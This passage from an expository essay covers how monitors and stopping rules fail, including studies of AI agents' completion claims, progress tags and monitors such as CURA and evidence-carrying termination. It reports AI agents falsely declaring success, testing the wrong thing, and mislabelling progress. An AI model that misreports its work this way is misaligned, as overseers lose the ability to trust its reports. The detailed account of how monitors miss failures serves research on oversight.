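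Some attempts at a better monitor failed too. For Seaquest, Codex was told to write monitors that recorded every kind of object and number, and to calibrate the ranges on normal runs. These monitors raised false alarms on 99.6% of unchanged runs, against a predicted maximum of 10%. In autoscaling, the researchers gave a language model daily summaries and let it decide when to call the agent. In 57% of the failing deployments, it called the agent before anything had changed, also against a predicted maximum of 10%.

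The size of the gap is also uncertain. In AppWorld, both registered definitions of failure produced too few failures, so the researchers chose another after seeing those results. They then registered it and repeated the test with 16 new programs, whose checks missed 95% of failures. When they pooled all programs written under the standard instructions, the 95% intervals for the share of failures missed were 40% to 83% in Seaquest, 8% to 100% in Kangaroo, 44% to 83% in autoscaling and 73% to 93% in AppWorld. AppWorld is the only setting where the checks clearly miss more than half of failures.

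Anyone writing checks should include at least one on the outcome itself, and test whether the checks detect failures before relying on them. Where a program can observe its own success, a one-line rule did better in every environment except Craftax than the checks that agents wrote under the standard instructions.

### Baselines that decline with the process

Many monitors have no fixed standard and compare the process with its own recent past. Suppose an agent files new inspection reports in the archive, and a monitor counts the agent's correct filings each week. The monitor raises an alarm if the count is more than 10% below the average of the previous eight weeks. The number of incoming reports stays the same, but the count falls by 1% a week.

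Suppose an agent files 1% fewer reports correctly each week, and a monitor raises an alarm when a week's count is more than 10% below the average of the previous eight weeks. Because the average declines too, each week's count is only 4.4% below it. The monitor never raises an alarm, although after a year the agent files 41% fewer reports correctly than at the start. A monitor that used the first week as a fixed baseline would raise an alarm in the eleventh week of the decline. An average over the previous *w* weeks lags the current week by about (*w* + 1)/2 weeks, so a steady decline of *r* per week puts the count roughly *r*(*w* + 1)/2 below the average. With eight weeks and a 10% limit, the monitor detects only declines faster than about 2.3% a week.

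A regression test records how a program behaves now and fails if a later change alters that behaviour, so a test written for faulty code can make the fault the baseline. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, inserted faults into 145 past updates to three open-source projects and had a language model write regression tests for the faulty versions. Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of the tests enforced the fault, meaning they passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. Only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed it.

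Test generators of this kind normally discard any test that fails on the current code, so they would have discarded the tests that revealed the fault. Charoosaei and colleagues kept those tests only to count them. Of the tests that enforced a fault, 83% to 91% still did so after several later updates to the projects. When a developer corrects such a fault, the test fails, and the correction looks like a new error. The faults were artificial, and the researchers chose ones that the projects' existing tests had missed, so the percentages do not apply to all bugs.

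A company can avoid this dependence by fixing the baseline when somebody has confirmed from other evidence that the process works, and then changing it only by explicit decision. A fixed baseline causes more false alarms when conditions change for good reasons. The general monitor in *Blind to What They Can Fix*, which learned its ranges from a fixed set of normal runs, had this problem. A company can also use both kinds, with a moving baseline to detect sudden drops and a fixed one to detect slow decline.

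### When the process decides when the monitor runs

An agent may call a reviewer only when it is unsure of its work. Suppose it makes 100 errors and is unsure about 30 of them. A reviewer that catches 90% of the errors it examines will find 27. Its records will show a detection rate of 90%, but it catches only 27% of all the agent's errors. Even a perfect reviewer would catch only 30%.

A failure can also disable a check in a less obvious way, by preventing the event that triggers it. In one of the Seaquest programs that Cao and colleagues studied, a check tested whether the number of divers on board rose by one whenever the submarine touched a diver. When the researchers made divers swim away from the submarine, it no longer reached any of them, so the check, though correct, had nothing to test. Rescues fell from 3.6 per run to zero, and the program raised no alarm in any of its ten runs.

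A record of how often each check applies would reveal this. Cao and colleagues used 20 normal runs to find the usual range of each check's contradiction count, and raised an alarm when a count left its range. This method missed 61% of the Seaquest failures. When they also used the range of confirmations, it missed 15%, with alarms on about 4% of unchanged runs. They had chosen the settings on the same data, which makes these results look better than they should. With the settings fixed, the method missed 11% to 20% of failures in other groups of Codex programs, but 48% in programs by six other models.

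The design change is to run the monitor on a schedule or event that the observed process does not control, and to raise an alarm if the monitor runs less often than expected. If the archive's stopping monitor runs only when the agent reports that it has finished, the monitor cannot catch an agent that repeats the same search forever. Ordinary code outside the agent could instead run the monitor after every 20 searches.

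### The AWS status page

On 28 February 2017, an employee of Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing and storage to other companies, entered a command incorrectly and removed too many servers from S3, its storage service, in Northern Virginia. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* gives the time of the command as 9:37 a.m. and the time S3 returned to normal as 1:54 p.m. Meanwhile, AWS's public status page showed everything operating normally, according to eWeek's *AWS Outage Shows Even the Most Reliable Cloud Platforms Crash*.

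AWS staff set the status of each service through an administration console that depended on S3, so they knew about the outage but could not enter it. The fault lay only in the equipment that carried the information, not in the evidence or anyone's judgement. Staff used Twitter and a banner on the status page until 11:37, when they could update the individual services again. This was about 50 minutes before S3 began to serve requests.

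AWS later changed the console to run across several regions so that an outage in one need not disable it, though a fault that hits all of them at once still could. A status page could also give every entry an expiry time and mark the entry "unknown" if nobody renews it. This would not recover the missing information, but the page would no longer show an old status as current.

### Watchdog timers and shared clocks

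Small computers in cars, pumps and other machines often have a watchdog timer, a counter that the software resets at regular intervals while it is working properly. If the software hangs, the resets stop, the counter runs out, and the watchdog restarts the processor.

Both the processor and the counter need a clock, an electronic component that produces a steady series of pulses. If they share one and it stops, the processor freezes and can no longer reset the counter, but the counter stops too, so it never reaches its limit and the watchdog never restarts the machine. If the shared clock slows to half speed, every task takes twice as long and the software resets the counter half as often. The counter also takes twice as long to run out, so the watchdog still doesn't respond.

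Engineers give the watchdog its own clock so that it doesn't depend on the processor's. Some watchdogs also restart the processor if it resets the watchdog's timer too early, which can reveal that the processor's clock is running too fast.

Giving a watchdog timer a separate clock does not help if the wrong part of the software resets the counter. A background routine may keep resetting it on time while the main program hangs, so the watchdog detects only whether that routine is running. Designers can avoid this by allowing a reset only after every important task has recorded progress.

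### Silence read as health

Unlike a watchdog, which treats silence as a fault, many monitors treat it as a sign that nothing is wrong. Three self-published accounts describe this mistake, but none offers independent confirmation. Two are presented as the work of AI agents, and the third describes an operator's own experiment.

In *The detector got better. The system didn't get worse* (Iskander, 2026), an agent describes a weekly program that looks for patterns in its logged failures. The program returns "insufficient data" if the log has fewer than five entries. It returned this three weeks in a row, which the agent took as a good sign. During the previous month, the detector that feeds the log had gained new checks, such as one for error messages in a job's output. The next weekly run found six failures. Iskander concludes that such failures had been happening all along. This is plausible,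 but confirming it would require running the new detector on the old output.

How much silence should worry an operator depends on how often failures normally occur. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a detector is broken and reports nothing, and that a working detector catches every failure. If the process normally fails in half of all weeks, the probability that the detector is broken after three silent weeks is

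0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5³) ≈ 67%.

If the process fails in only one week in 20, the same silence raises the probability only from 20% to 23%.

Bob (2026), in *Three Monitors That Lied To Me Today*, reports three checks on an agent's own software that returned "ok" without enough evidence:

- One check was supposed to confirm that the software recorded each time it shortened a long output. It only tested whether the folder for these records existed. The main part of the program never called the recording function, and a scan of 17,637 conversations found no records at all. Like the valve light at Three Mile Island, the check responded to something other than the event that mattered.
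- Another check confirmed that three scripts used a protective setting. Other scripts could start the same program without going through those three, so they had no protection.
- The last check looked for declines in quality. When it found one, it compared results within each category of work, and cancelled the alarm if no category showed a decline. It also cancelled the alarm when every category had too few results to show anything.

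Bob's remedy for the last check was to add a third result, "can't tell", for cases with too little data. A monitor may then return "ok" only if it has received enough evidence to support that result.

*The Observation System* describes an experiment from January and February 2026 in which one AI system observed another. The observer, a Claude Opus model, woke about every three hours and analysed the files the observed system had produced. A separate process was supposed to copy these files into the observer's folder, but it failed almost at once. For 15 consecutive cycles the observer analysed empty folders, and every log entry passed the automatic format checks. The observed system was still working, and by the end of the experiment 61 of its files were waiting to be copied.

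The observer recorded that it had found nothing new and recommended running less often. But it had no count of the files the agent had produced, so it could not distinguish an idle agent from a broken connection. Comparing the number of files sent with the number received would have revealed the fault in the first empty cycle after the agent produced a file. The format checks could not detect it, because an entry about an empty folder can be well formed.

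A system can also get a high overall accuracy score while detecting nothing. *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026), from a research group at Massachusetts General Hospital, describes a system that learned to detect symptoms in medical records. For a symptom that 3% of patients had, it reached 95% accuracy without detecting a single case. A system that always answered "no" would have scored 97%. The problem is clear from the share of real cases detected, which was zero.

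The archive's stopping monitor is vulnerable to the same mistake. If the search index crashes and returns empty lists instead of error messages, the monitor will count 50 searches without a new relevant report and mark the work complete. In a working archive, most of the agent's searches return some reports it already has, so the monitor could count only searches that return documents and report "can't tell" after several empty results in a row.

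## How well AI agents and their monitors judge when work is finished

The archive's stopping monitor counts searches that find nothing new, but other signals can also end an agent's work. These signals tend to accompany finished work, but all of them can also appear before the work is done.

| Stopping signal | What it measures | Why it can appear too early |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own declaration | The model has produced output that counts as finishing | The model overlooks a remaining step |
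| A checklist that the agent fills in | The agent has ticked every item | The list lacks an item, or the agent ticks one wrongly |
| An answer that has stopped changing | Successive drafts have nearly the same meaning | The agent repeats the same mistake |
| A second model's verdict | Another model accepts the work | Both models make the same mistake |
| A fixed budget | The agent has used up its steps, time or money | The task needs more than the budget allows |
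| An outside test | A particular condition holds | The test does not cover what is missing |

A budget runs out regardless of what the model writes, and an outside test can be independent of the agent if someone else wrote it. The other stopping signals all depend on a language model's output. When a stopping monitor misses an error, the error stays in the result. A false alarm wastes money, and the agent may spoil good work by continuing.

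### Where agents get their stopping signal

Of the 17 agent frameworks surveyed in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, 13 stop on a signal from the model. Wang and colleagues recorded that six of these stop when a reply requests no tool, three when the model calls a finishing tool, and two when its text contains a set phrase. The documentation for the other two does not specify the signal's form. Of the three that use ordinary code, LlamaIndex stops when the developer's program returns a stop event, Semantic Kernel stops after a fixed number of rounds, and Dify checks a condition set by the developer and a limit on rounds.

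Wang and colleagues also read the source code of five systems that run inside finished products, such as voice assistants and home automation. All five check whether the model's reply requests a tool, and three combine this with a limit on the number of steps.

A reply without a tool request is weak evidence that an agent has finished, because the agent may also send such a reply to ask a question or comment on its progress. In one of Wang and colleagues' simulations, 45.5% of the runs that treated such a reply as completion stalled because the agent wrote a message when it should have acted.

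### What models report about their own progress

*The Unreliable Progress Bar* uses simulated customer-service tasks from the τ²-bench benchmark. In the main experiment, the agent had to end every message to the customer with a tag for the stage of the task: gathering information, ready to act, partly done, or completed. Wang and colleagues checked the tags against a replay of the environment. They could not tell "gathering information" from "ready to act" in the replay, so they accepted either tag before the agent's first change.

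Seven of the eleven models that ran all the telephone-company tasks added a tag to at least 93% of their messages, and the other four rarely did. The table gives the share of correct reports for four OpenAI models, from oldest to newest.

| Model | Before acting | Partly done | After completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90.6% | 5.8% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.4% | 11.5% | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 42.3% | 67.5% |
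| GPT-6 Astra | 99.6% | 100% | 48.1% |

GPT-6 Astra wrapped all its replies in a data format that hid the tags from the scoring program, and GPT-5.6 Sol wrapped about a third of its replies this way. As a result, GPT-6 Astra originally scored 0% at every stage, although all its tags for partly done tasks were correct. The table gives both models' results after the researchers removed the wrapper. The models also ran with different reasoning settings, so differences in the table may not be due to model generation alone.

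The low scores on partly done tasks overstate how often a monitor would stop an agent too early. Among the five models that did worst at this stage, 82% to 90% of the wrong tags named a stage that the agent had already left. Those tags would still let the agent continue, which is the right decision. The other 10% to 18% marked the task as complete and would have stopped the agent too early.

GPT-6 Astra made the opposite error. When it mislabeled the stage after a task was complete, it always named an earlier one, so a monitor that relied on its tags would have kept it working. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 also did worse after completion than during the task. In 42 opportunities, excluding tasks that ended with a transfer to a human, GPT-6 Astra never reported completion before the customer had indicated that the problem was solved. This may be sensible, since an agent that has not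 heard whether a repair worked has reason to wait, but Wang and colleagues do not claim that caution was the cause.

A separate experiment tested nine models in scripted conversations with an unfinished task. When the researchers withdrew a tool that the agent needed and assigned the remaining step to another system, the share of replies that claimed completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4%, even though the task was still unfinished. The models seem to have treated having nothing left to do as a sign that the task was complete. Because the two changes were made together, the experiment cannot separate their effects.

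### Agents that stop too early

*DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents built on five language models could get someone else's research code running on a new machine. For each of 51 tasks, the agent received a paper, its code and a nearly empty computer. It had to install whatever the code needed, run a simple test, and report whether it had succeeded. A hidden test then ran a short version of an experiment from the paper.

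The best model passed 51.0% of the hidden tests and the worst 7.8%. Of the 181 failed runs, the agent ended 102, and the rest hit a time or step limit. The agent reported success in 60 of those 102 runs and partial success in 32. Agents reported success in at most 73 successful runs, so at least 45% of all success reports were false. Reports of partial success were much more reliable. Agents ended 33 runs with such a report, and only one of those runs passed the hidden test.

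In 86 of the 102 runs, the agents had checked their work by running a real part of the code, but they had tested the wrong thing or too little of it. Wang, Qian and colleagues call this self-validation drift. One task involved AdaLoRA, a method for adapting a language model to new work by training relatively few parameters. GPT-5.3-Codex installed the main package, wrote a small test with a toy model, saw it pass and reported success. The hidden test ran the paper's own training script with a real model and failed because a library that the toy test had not needed was missing.

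The agent decided what its own test would check, so anything it overlooked in the installation could also be missing from the test. The instructions may have contributed, since they asked only for a simple test and did not describe the hidden one. An agent can reduce this risk by basing its test on the paper's experiment, as the researchers recommend, though it may still choose the wrong experiment.

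### What a claim of success is worth

Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *CURA*, studied an agent that operates a desktop computer from screenshots. It fully solved 290 of 361 tasks, and its mean score was above a human reference score. Of its 71 failed runs, 64 ended with a claim of success, six ran out of steps, and a content filter stopped one. The agent could have declared failure at any step but never did in about 9,100 model calls. However, a separate check before the work began refused 20 of the 27 impossible tasks.

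The agent claimed success 331 times and was right 267 times, or 80.7%. It solved 80.3% of all tasks, so a monitor that ignored the claims and always predicted success would have been right almost as often. The agent claimed success after 92% of its successes and 90% of its failures, so a claim barely changes the odds that the task is done.

A much weaker agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, was right in only 44.9% of its claims. But it solved just 32.1% of the tasks, so a claim from it raised the probability of success by almost 13 percentage points. Its claims were therefore more informative than the stronger agent's, which were true more often because that agent succeeded more often.

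The stronger agent's text often contained signs of trouble before it falsely claimed to be finished. In one failed run it wrote "Wait, I've been going in circles" and later reported that it was done. Phrases about changing approach or being stuck appeared in 83% of failed runs and 45% of successful runs. Part of this difference is due to length, since failed runs were 2.4 times as long.

### An alarm that does not ask the agent

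CURA is a monitor that uses such signs and never asks the agent whether it has succeeded. At each step it combines six measurements, including how much text the agent produces, how often it mentions changing approach, and how unusual the changes on the screen are. The combined score S is higher when the step looks less like a normal step in a successful run. CURA accumulates these scores by the rule

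W_t = max(0, W_(t−1) + S_t − 0.5).

W starts at zero, and the alarm goes off when it reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 16.97, a run whose score stays at 1.5 adds 1 to W at each step and triggers the alarm after 17 steps. A single odd step has little effect, because later normal steps bring W back towards zero.

Kumar and colleagues used successful runs to set CURA's alarm threshold so that, with 95% confidence, at most 10% of successful runs would trigger a false alarm. At this threshold, CURA detected 42.3% of failures, typically 31 steps before the end, and raised false alarms in 6.6% of successful runs. The guarantee covers only false alarms, and only while successful runs resemble those used for calibration. When the researchers moved the monitor to a system with a stronger planning model, the false-alarm rate tripled.

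CURA works best on long, repetitive failures. It detected 61% of failures in tasks with several applications, 22% in browser tasks, and none in document and media-player tasks. Many of the failures it missed were short runs in which the agent made a mistake, didn't notice and claimed success. In one document task, the agent's plan contained wrong assumptions about the required style, but the agent carried it out normally, so its behaviour gave no sign of the error. CURA doesn't rely on the agent's claim of success, but its evidence still comes from the agent's behaviour.

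### Agents that continue after finishing

Coding agents often keep working after their work is good enough. In *Done, But Still Working*, Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) replayed about 6,000 recorded runs in which agents tried to fix problems in real software. They scored the agents' intermediate versions with hidden tests to see whether further work had improved the result.

The main model tested, Qwen3.6-27B, ran an average of 18 more commands after its code first passed the software's existing tests. In mini-SWE-agent, a simple agent program, this extra work made up 42% of the cost of those runs, yet in 80% to 87% of them the agent submitted the same version it had when the tests first passed. In SWE-agent, a more elaborate program, the extra work made up 66% of the cost.

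In another test, the researchers asked the agent whether it wanted to submit when one of its own tests first passed. It chose to submit in 6% to 7% of 439 cases. In 61% to 72% of the cases where it continued, its code already passed the hidden tests. Continuing was not always wasteful, however, because the code failed the hidden tests in about 30% of the runs where one of the agent's own tests had passed.

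A simple alternative is to stop when the same version has passed the agent's tests twice. When the researchers compared the two methods on the same runs, this rule saved 20.8% of the cost, and a judge, which was the same model in a new conversation, saved 14.0%. These figures don't show that the rule chose better versions. In a repetition on 386 new runs, the rule saved 22.8% and the share of solved tasks fell by one percentage point. The uncertainty was too large to rule out a fall of more than two points, the limit the researchers had set in advance.

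Whether a rule stops too early depends on what the agent would have done next. Yang and colleagues write the resulting change in the share of solved tasks as

ΔQ = −r × u × δ.

A rule that ends runs early lowers the share of solved tasks by about r × u × δ, where r is the share of runs it ends, u is the share of those in which the agent would later have changed its code, and δ is the net number of repairs per change, counting each change that breaks working code as −1. In SWE-agent, u was 40% and δ was 0.08. If the rule ends 90% of runs, the loss is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.08, or about 2.9 percentage points, close to the measured 2.8. In mini-SWE-agent, u was only 10%, and the loss was 0.3 points. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, δ was negative because later changes broke more code than they repaired, so stopping early increased the share of solved tasks by 0.9 points.

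A company can measure r and u by watching its own agents, but measuring δ requires a reference. The agent's test results cannot show whether its next change will fix an error those tests do not cover.

### Agents that do not act on their own judgement

An agent may also keep going when its own assessment suggests that it should stop. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave agents questions to answer with a search tool and up to eight actions. In some tests the tool had failed and returned paragraphs that belonged to other questions. After each result, the researchers asked the model whether the result was useful, but they did so in a copy of the conversation so that the question could not affect the agent's behaviour in the original.

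The seven models judged 97% to 100% of the failed tool's results useless. Most of them also usually recognised a relevant paragraph when they received one, so they were not just calling everything useless. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven models answered at most 7% of questions, and on the rest they kept searching until they had used all their actions. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered only one of 284 questions on its own. When the researchers forced it to answer after five useless results, it got 114 of the 284 right from memory.

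Zhang and colleagues investigated what makes an agent stop by comparing runs at the same step. In some runs, the model had judged every result so far useless. In others, it had judged the latest result useless but an earlier one useful. An agent that acts on accumulated failures should stop more often in the first case, but none of the four open models did so without help.

Better instructions changed when the models stopped more than why they stopped. When the prompt mentioned the budget of eight actions, the smaller models mostly answered on the eighth. With a budget of 16, they waited until the sixteenth, used about twice as many searches and did no better. An instruction to answer after five useless results had only a partial effect, and showing the models a running count of them did not make them act on it.

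The researchers then moved the decision into the program that runs the agent. Once the model had judged five results in a row useless, the program allowed it only to answer. The share of correct answers, averaged over working and failing tools, rose by about 3 to 10 percentage points in four open models and Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude Haiku 4.5's share rose from 50.1% to 59.8%.

These agents judged the failed results correctly, so they had no blind spot for them. They needed a way to act on that judgement, which a few lines of ordinary code supplied. The archive monitor's limit of 50 fruitless searches is a similar rule, and it ends pointless searching without revealing the reports on "wastage". The right limit also depends on the tool. In the experiment, tools that recovered did so after at most three failures, but if a tool took longer, a limit of five could make an agent give up just before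 it recovered.

### Stopping when the answer stops changing

Some systems use one model to write an answer and another to criticise it, then repeat the process for a fixed number of rounds. Shrivastava (2026), in *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, proposes stopping when the answer settles. A small local model converts each draft into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. If e_t is the vector for round t, the distance between successive drafts is

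d_t = 1 − cos(e_t, e_(t−1)).

Two drafts with the same meaning should have a distance close to zero. From the second round on, a program goes through four conditions in order, which Shrivastava calls a halt cascade:

1. If the critic has approved the answer, stop.
2. If the last two distances are both below 0.06, stop.
3. If a quality score from a third model has failed to rise, stop.
4. If the number of rounds has reached its limit, stop.

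If none of these conditions holds, the writer produces another draft. For the question "Are both Cypress and Ajuga genera?", the distances after rounds two, three and four were 0.144, 0.027 and 0.007, so the program stopped after the fourth round instead of the sixth.

Shrivastava describes the method as stopping only when the answer has stopped both changing and improving, but in the published code condition 2 alone is enough. The correct answer to the example question is "no". If a writer answered "yes, both are genera" in the same words every time, the distances would be zero, and condition 2 would apply after round three, as soon as there are two distances. Condition 3 could stop the program a round earlier, because an identical draft gets the same quality score. A confident, repeated mistake therefore ends the process sooner than an answer that is still improving. Like resampling, the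 check can miss self-consistent errors.

On 60 test questions, a simplified version with only the distance check and the round limit used 38% fewer tokens than six full rounds, with almost the same average quality. The complete cascade used 129% more tokens because it called the quality judge in every round. Relying on the critic's approval to decide when to stop still led to six rounds every time.

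A single round scored at least as well as six and used 86% fewer tokens, so the distance check saved tokens mainly by ending revisions that weren't improving the answer. An idealised rule that picked the draft with the highest quality score did much better than any practical rule, which suggests that choosing the best draft matters more than detecting when the drafts stop changing much. The same small model wrote, criticised and scored the answers, so the scores may not reflect its own mistakes.

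### Stopping only with evidence

*When May an Agent Stop?* (Liu, 2026) proposes a stricter method called evidence-carrying termination. The agent may finish only if a fixed program can trace every required part of its answer to recorded evidence. The program uses three documents. A contract specifies what the answer must contain, which evidence counts and which calculations the agent may use. A ledger holds a receipt for each tool call, showing the result and what the result refers to. The agent writes a certificate that states each part of the answer, the receipts that support it and the calculation.

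Suppose a user asks how much more a shop sold in April than in March. The contract requires one figure, the difference between the two months' sales at that shop. The ledger contains receipts for April sales of 5,200 and March sales of 4,700, and the agent's certificate cites both and claims a difference of 500. The program then makes these checks:

1. It confirms that the certificate belongs to this task and this ledger. For this it compares digests, short codes computed from the documents' contents, which change if anyone alters a document.
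2. It checks that the certificate contains every required figure and no forbidden extra ones.
3. It looks up each receipt and confirms that the tool call succeeded.
4. It checks that the receipts refer to the right shop and months.
5. It confirms that the contract allows the calculation, then repeats it and compares the result with the claimed 500.

If every check succeeds, the program returns "complete". Otherwise it returns "continue" with the reasons. An agent that cited February's sales by mistake would fail the fourth check, even if its explanation were convincing.

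Liu tested evidence-carrying termination on 288 artificial cases in which the agent should have continued, for example because a figure was missing or a receipt referred to the wrong date. The method approved none, while the main comparison, a checker taken from existing agent software, approved 252. A language model that received the full record approved 56 and also rejected 18 of 36 correct answers. Liu designed most of these faults to break requirements that the program checks, so this result shows that the checks work but doesn't show that they cover every fault that might occur in practice.

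A second experiment let agents continue after a rejection. When they started from incomplete work, agents with evidence-carrying termination stopped without sufficient support in 0 of 66 runs, compared with 40 of 66 for agents with the existing software. They also completed slightly more tasks overall, 97 of 132 compared with 92. The checking used about 4,650 more tokens per run.

### When the contract omits a requirement

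Evidence-carrying termination removes the agent's judgement from the final decision, but the contract still defines what counts as complete. Suppose the user in the example wanted the sales difference for both of the company's shops, but the contract mentions only one. If the agent's receipts for that shop are genuine and its calculation is correct, the program returns "complete" even though half the answer is missing.

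The indistinguishability argument implies that better receipts and more exact arithmetic would not help, because the certificate, the ledger and the contract are the same whether the user wanted one shop or two.

In one test, Liu removed the check that every required figure is present, and the program approved all 36 cases in which the agent had left one out. The other checks could not catch the omissions because they only examine figures that are present. Similarly, if the contract omits a requirement, the program will not detect the agent's failure to meet it.

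The omission can even prevent a correct answer. If the contract forbids extra figures, an agent that notices the second shop and includes it will fail the second check. To get approval, it would have to delete the part of the answer the user needs.

Liu acknowledges this limit. The method certifies that the record supports the answer under the contract, but it assumes that the contract is adequate and the receipts are honest. The agent cannot lower the standard to fit its work, because it does not write the contract during the run. But if the same model had drafted the contract beforehand, it could have overlooked the second shop then too. A person may also leave such a gap. If the person who lists the search terms for an archive contract does not know the word "wastage", a search without it will satisfy the contract, even if the contract requires a receipt for every term on the list.

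### Why a budget guarantees an end

Any signal that depends on the work may fail to appear, since a critic may never approve, an answer may keep changing, and a test may never pass. A budget ends the run anyway. Shrivastava proves this for the halt cascade by showing that the round number rises by one each time and the program stops when it reaches the limit, whatever the other conditions return. The proof bounds only the number of rounds, so a developer also needs a time limit for each call in case one never returns.

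Reaching a budget limit doesn't show that an agent has finished its task. A limit of 100 steps takes effect at step 100 whether the agent finished at step 60, needs one more step or has made no progress. Developers choose default limits before they know the task, and in Wang and colleagues' survey these range from 5 rounds in Semantic Kernel to 500 in OpenHands. If anything, reaching the limit suggests failure, since failed runs in the *CURA* study were on average much longer than successful ones.

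A fixed budget can still be a good stopping rule on average. In Shrivastava's test, always stopping after three rounds saved 53% of the tokens, more than the distance check did, with no visible loss of quality. But the developer needs earlier results of known quality to choose the number of rounds, and that number may be wrong for a particular task.

Telling an agent its budget is a separate decision from enforcing one. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, stating the budget kept some models from answering too early but led them to use every available search. The combination of a stated budget and the enforced limit of five useless results performed about as well as or better than either alone in all 14 planned comparisons. The enforced limit usually ended fruitless searches before the budget ran out, and the budget stopped any run that never reached the limit.

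The program should record whether a run ended because the work was judged complete or because the budget ran out. If a run that ran out of budget is labelled "complete", the user won't know that the work may be unfinished. For the archive search, the record could also include the Good–Turing estimate when the run stopped, so the user can see whether the agent's searches were still likely to find new reports.

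## Testing a monitor with planted faults

The Good–Turing estimate covers only reports that the agent's searches can return. To learn about the others, the company could add reports on corroded pipes to the archive and count how many the agent has found when the monitor marks the search complete. Each added report the agent missed is a known error in its result. A planted fault is an error that someone deliberately introduces to see whether a monitor reports it. Because that person knows where the error is, it serves as a reference, like the paper Mariotte fixed to the wall.

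### Mills's estimate

In the early 1970s the software engineer Harlan Mills proposed planting faults in a program to estimate how many real ones it contains. If testers find real and planted faults equally easily, they should find about the same share of each. When they have found *n* real faults and *s* of the *S* planted ones, the estimated total number of real faults is

N = n × S / s.

The textbook chapter *Fault-Based Testing* (2007) compares planting faults in a program to tagging fish. Wardens tag 1,000 chub and release them into a lake. If fishermen then catch 50 tagged chub and 300 untagged ones, the lake holds about 6,000 untagged chub. The wardens cannot use the same tags to estimate the number of trout, because trout may be harder to catch. Likewise, testers cannot use planted faults to estimate the number of real faults, because the real ones may be harder to find. Cameron (2013),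 in *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy*, adds that the testers should not know that faults have been planted.

In the archive, the agent has found 80 real reports. Suppose the company plants ten more, eight with familiar words and two with "wastage". The agent finds the eight, so the estimate is 80 × 10/8 = 100, which is right. If all ten use the agent's own vocabulary, the agent finds all ten and the estimate is 80. The company would conclude that nothing is missing, and the test would have certified that the blind spot does not exist. (In both cases the company has to remove the planted reports afterwards, or somebody may send a crew to repair a sound pipe.)

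Even well-chosen faults give only a rough estimate if there are few of them. If the planter words each report at random, with a 20% chance of using "wastage", the number of faults the monitor finds will vary by luck.

| Planted reports found | Estimated total | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80 | 11% |
| 9 | 89 | 27% |
| 8 | 100 | 30% |
| 7 | 114 | 20% |
| 6 or fewer | 133 or more | 12% |

With 100 planted reports, the estimate would usually fall between 91 and 111. But planting more reports does not correct a bias in the choice of faults. If the agent finds a share *r* of the real reports and a share *p* of the planted ones, the estimate approaches the true total multiplied by *r*/*p*. It is too low when the planted reports are easier to find than the real ones, and too high when they are harder.

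According to the testing company QATestLab's *Estimation of Number of Errors. Mills Model. Part II*, Mills added a second step because testers who plant one fault and find it would otherwise conclude that they had found every real fault too. For example, testers might find all *S* planted faults and no real one. If the program contained a real fault that was as easy to find as the others, it would be equally likely to turn up at any point in the order of discovery. The chance that it would come last, and so still be undiscovered, is 1/(*S* + 1), which is 50% with one planted fault and 5% with 19. The calculation assumes that all the faults are equally easy to find, which is not true of the reports on "wastage".

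### Mutation testing

Software developers use planted faults mainly to test their tests. In mutation testing, a tool makes many copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small change, such as a deleted statement or "less than" replaced by "less than or equal to". The developers run their tests on every mutant, and a test kills a mutant if it gives a different result than it does on the original program. The mutation score is the share of mutants killed.

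Some mutants behave the same as the original program, so no test can kill them. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) cites estimates that 5% to 20% of mutants are equivalent in this way. No general method can identify all of them, and any left in the count make the tests look worse than they are.

*Fault-Based Testing* gives the example of a program that converts the line endings of text files. Seven tests killed one of four mutants, a score of 25%, or 33% without the one equivalent mutant. An eighth test, on a file with mixed line endings, killed another. It should have killed the last one too, but that mutant and the original failed in the same way. The original already had a fault, which surprised the textbook's writers, one of whom used the program regularly. The comparison treated the original as correct, so it could not reveal this fault. Comparing the output with a known correct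 result would have revealed it.

Mutation testing assumes that programmers usually write nearly correct code, so that a small change can imitate a real fault. It also assumes that tests which detect small faults detect most complicated ones, which is called the coupling effect.

### Do artificial faults resemble real ones?

*Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) examined 357 faults that developers had corrected in five Java programs. For each fault, it compared the developers' tests with and without a test that exposes the fault. If mutants are good substitutes, that test should also detect mutants that the others miss. It did so for 73% of the faults, partly because it ran more of the code. When the extra test ran no new lines, it detected additional mutants in only 59% of cases.

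That left 95 faults with no matching mutant. Better rules for making mutants could have produced matches for 32 of them, but the other 63, more than one in six of all faults, had no obvious match. Most of these 63 came from a wrong algorithm, which a small change to correct code is unlikely to reproduce. Charoosaei and colleagues also warn that standard mutants may include too many simple arithmetic and logical errors and too few faults in algorithms and data structures.

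Mutation scores are still useful for comparing tests. Just and colleagues generated 35,141 sets of tests automatically and found that sets with higher scores were more likely to detect the real faults. In four of the five programs, the score was a better predictor than the share of code the tests ran.

Later results depend on what counts as a match. Laurent, Gaffney and Ventresque (2022), in *Re-visiting the coupling between mutants and real faults*, used two mutation tools on 337 real faults and found at least one matching mutant for 80.7% of them. Gay and Salahirad (2023), in *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults*, also considered how many tests failed and why. Only 51% of 144 faults had a strong match by that stricter standard.

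Hand-written faults may have the opposite bias. Andrews (2005) found that mutants resembled real faults, whereas hand-planted faults seemed harder to detect than real ones. Planting such faults would make Mills's formula overestimate how many real faults remain. The evidence is thin because, according to Just and colleagues, only one of the eight programs in that study contained real faults.

### Threat images at airports

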